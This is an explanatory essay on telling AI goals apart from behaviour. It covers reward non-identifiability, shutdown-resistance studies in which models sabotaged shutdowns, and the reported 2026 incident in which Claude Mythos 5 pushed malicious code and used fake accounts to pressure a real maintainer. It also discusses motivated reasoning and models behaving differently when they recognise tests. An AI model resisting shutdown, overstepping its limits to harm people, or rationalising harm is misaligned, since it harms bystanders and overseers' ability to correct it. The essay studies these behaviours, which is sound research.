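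We can extend each account to every situation the assistant might meet, so watching it in new environments does not help us choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that looking for the simplest account fails to rule out the second one, even though most people would reject it as perverse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. Suppose a sensible description of a person's goals and biases takes 1,500 bits. A few extra instructions can reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner prefer low rewards to high ones. The two reversals cancel, so the opposite account fits equally well and takes perhaps 1,510 bits.

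The account with no goal may be shorter than either. Any program that describes a goal and a planner can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the goal. The shortest program for the policy alone is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any account of it. If the policy takes 1,200 bits, turning it into an account with no goal by adding "follow this rule and want nothing" takes perhaps 10 more.

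A sensible account probably needs information that the policy does not supply, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally and call it a conjecture. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account has to separate the part of each price that reflects taste from the part that reflects bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is one character long.

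People nevertheless agree fairly often about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because people cannot derive them from observation alone. The assumptions suit people. For example, people evolved to avoid death, so it is reasonable to assume that they want to survive. An observer who attributes a postponed shutdown to self-preservation is making the same assumption about a system with a very different origin.

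### What the fitting goals share

If we assume a planner, we can describe everything that remains uncertain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) does this for several kinds of data.

One source of uncertainty is a bonus that the agent later pays back. Suppose a reward counts for 10 per cent less with each step of delay. We give the robot 9 extra points for entering a corridor and take away 10 when it leaves on the next step. The later 10 points are worth 9 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel. (If the robot waits in the corridor, a charge of 1 point per step keeps the sums equal.) The general formula adds

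γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward, where γ is the discount, here 0.9, and Φ is any number we care to attach to each situation. In the example, Φ is 10 for the corridor and 0 elsewhere. Two reward functions that differ in this way disagree about whether entering the corridor is good in itself, but agree on which route is best.

Different reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and whether this matters depends on how we want to use them. Skalse and colleagues show that any of them will usually do for computing the best policy in the same environment. But we can't pick one arbitrarily if we want to know what the agent values for its own sake.

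The problem is worse when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and we can infer from the agent's conduct that the action is worth 5 on average. A and B could be worth 4 and 6, or 0 and 10, or 10 and 0. If the same action always leads to A in a new environment, its value there could be 4, 0 or 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on outcomes in this way, data from one environment may not constrain an action's value at all wherever its consequences have changed. Developers face much the same problem when they infer a model's goals from tests and use them to predict its conduct after release.

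We can sometimes learn more about an agent's preferences if it makes mistakes. If it always picks the better of two options, we learn only which one it prefers. If it makes fewer mistakes when the gap in value is larger, and we know the formula relating the two, we can also calculate the gap from its error rate. In the formula that Skalse and colleagues use, choosing the better option 73 per cent of the time implies a gap of 1 unit, and 88 per cent implies a gap of 2.

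### When two names mean different drives

Two drives are behaviourally different if they would lead to different acts in some situation. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to create that situation.

Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which AI models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing human protectiveness, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might have something like "AI solidarity". A general aversion to harm should also lead a model to protect a person in the same position, but solidarity among AIs should not. Repeating the test with a human could therefore distinguish these two explanations. The first suggestion concerns where a drive came from, so it doesn't compete with the other two in the same way. For example, a model could have learned a general aversion to harm from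 human writing.

Some drives differ only in name. An assistant that wants to keep running would behave the same in every situation as one that wants to shut down and always fails. We couldn't tell them apart by reading the weights either, because if a network scores its options and picks the highest, we can reverse the sign of both the scores and the weights applied to them, and the network will do exactly the same thing. We say the assistant wants to keep running because we normally name a goal after what an agent competently brings about.

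For the assistant with no goal, however, predicting what a shutdown would lead to and only reacting to the announcement may be different processes inside the network, even though the conduct is the same. If researchers changed the predicted consequences, a network that makes such predictions might behave differently, while one that only reacts would have no prediction to change.

### Who resists a shutdown, and why?

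In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. The study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models.

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade also varied the instructions. One prompt included a request to "please allow" the shutdown even if the task was incomplete. A stronger one required the model to allow it, and the strongest added that this took priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Surprisingly, models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

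Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a 2025 investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, asked whether the models were simply unsure which instruction came first. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions of a similar test:

| What the model learned | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| A shutdown is coming, with no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
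| Complying takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

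The first figure, 93 per cent for Gemini, includes more than sabotage. Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to save work or look at a file, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Sometimes the model did nothing because it treated that as the way to accept a shutdown, so the clearer prompt also included an instruction to keep requesting problems.

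In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. In 89 per cent of these cases, the reasoning also raised the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

The last row is the best test of the two drives because, once the task is finished, only the survival drive would give a model a reason to resist. All three models complied. The row about replacement is less informative than it looks, because the clear instruction was still present and could have outweighed a survival drive.

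Suppose, using invented numbers, that finishing the task is worth 5 to a model, obeying an ordinary shutdown instruction is worth 4, and obeying one that takes precedence over everything is worth 10. Let s be the value of staying on. During the task, the model resists the ordinary instruction because 5 + s is more than 4. After the task, it complies if s is less than 4. If the instruction takes precedence, the model complies during the task if 5 + s is less than 10. Every value of s from 0 up to, but not including, 4 fits all three results. Google DeepMind likewise allows for a mild preference for self-preservation and concludes that this environment is too noisy to measure it. A sharper test would set staying on against something the model hardly cares about. For example, the model could choose between two equally good ways to finish a task, only one of which leads to its replacement.

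Palisade still found resistance under clear instructions, but this does not contradict these results. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts. But if small changes in wording matter this much, a developer can't count on having found the right words. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's thirteen models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

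A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the two explanations are compatible. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. On this view, resisting shutdown to finish a maths task is an example of the behaviour that worries safety researchers, and clear instructions merely outweigh the model's reason to resist. Someone replied that a model that avoids shutdown because of the task at hand is different from one that training has made seek its own preservation in general.

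Whether conduct can distinguish a drive to finish tasks from a drive to survive depends on the situation. A model whose only drive is to finish its task will let an operator switch it off once the operator cancels the task, whereas a model with a general drive to survive may not. But if an agent always has another long task waiting, both drives would almost always lead to the same actions, and we could learn very little from its ordinary conduct about which one it had.

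### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

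The model had described the maintainer as simulated. If it sincerely believed this, its main fault was a factual error, but if not, it was willing to harm a real person. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises again here, because false beliefs are part of the planner and the same act can follow from a decent goal and a false belief or from a bad goal and an accurate belief. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI's researchers did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real.

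In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They let one copy of the model continue the task and asked another directly about the situation.

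With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

These results rule out a simple lack of information. They don't show what the copy that carried on "believed", because the answers came from a different copy in a different situation. A model may be able to state a fact when asked but fail to use it during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have transferred better to answering questions than to long tasks.

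They also found signs of what they call "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the task continue. Less capable Claude models made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

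One-sided errors could also come from a fixed expectation that tests are simulated. However, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, without new evidence, which is some evidence for motivated reasoning instead. A stronger test would use a task that the model could complete only if the other person were real. A motivated reasoner should then lean towards calling the person real, while a model with a fixed expectation should still call them simulated.

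Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis, naming two problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Only the first requires the model to have an excuse. In AISI's replays, the models that attacked mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of their attacking runs, depending on the model. Many attacks therefore included no visible attempt to explain the harm away, which fits the second problem better than the first.

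The circumstances also mattered. Cyber Daily reports that AISI said a configuration error had left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. If the attack required both a task with no apparent solution and a model that would overstep its limits, we can't say what percentage of it was due to each, because removing either one would have prevented it.

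### The same restraint for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outside party in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 in none.

The two models that scored zero gave different reasons for not attacking. In their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. If those reasons are genuine, removing the obstacles should make GPT-5.5 attack more often and leave Opus 5.5's rate unchanged, a difference that can't be predicted from the zero rates alone.

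Awareness of being tested could also explain Opus 5.5's restraint. Newer Claude models recognised much more often that the scenarios were tests of alignment, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their data can't settle the question. Any situation that the model takes to be real would separate the two explanations, but such situations become harder to create as models get better at spotting tests.

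### What internal evidence adds

The evidence so far consists of the models' actions and the text they wrote. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify a model's account of its own reasons. Researchers can partly check such an account against activity inside the network.

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, looks for directions that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The researchers subtracted averages, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, but compared the model's activity when it answered under instructions that encouraged the trait with its activity under instructions that discouraged it. Adding the sycophancy direction to the model's activity made its answers more sycophantic, and the strength of the direction just before an answer helped predict how sycophantic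 that answer would be.

Such steering shows that a direction can produce a kind of conduct. To find out whether it did so in a particular case, researchers have to measure the direction in that case, remove it, and see whether the conduct changes. Even then, other directions may produce the same conduct, as with the refusal direction.

The name of the direction needs its own test. Suppose researchers find a "self-preservation" direction, and erasing it cuts shutdown resistance from 90 to 30 per cent. The prompts they used to find it may also have conveyed urgency or commitment to a task. To check, they could erase the direction and give the model a hard task with no threat of shutdown. If the model gives up sooner than it did with the direction intact, the direction carries at least some persistence and the name is too narrow. If erasing a separately found "persistence" direction has the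 same effects in every test, the two names do not distinguish separate drives in that model.

Internal evidence can also help when it is hard to build a situation that separates two drives. If a model keeps recognising that it is being tested, researchers may be able to weaken the internal signs of that recognition. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the model misbehaved more often in some evaluations. The same experiment on Opus 5.5 could indicate how much of its restraint depends on recognising the test. As a control, researchers would need to weaken random directions in the model's activations by the same amount, because any large enough disturbance can make a model behave worse.
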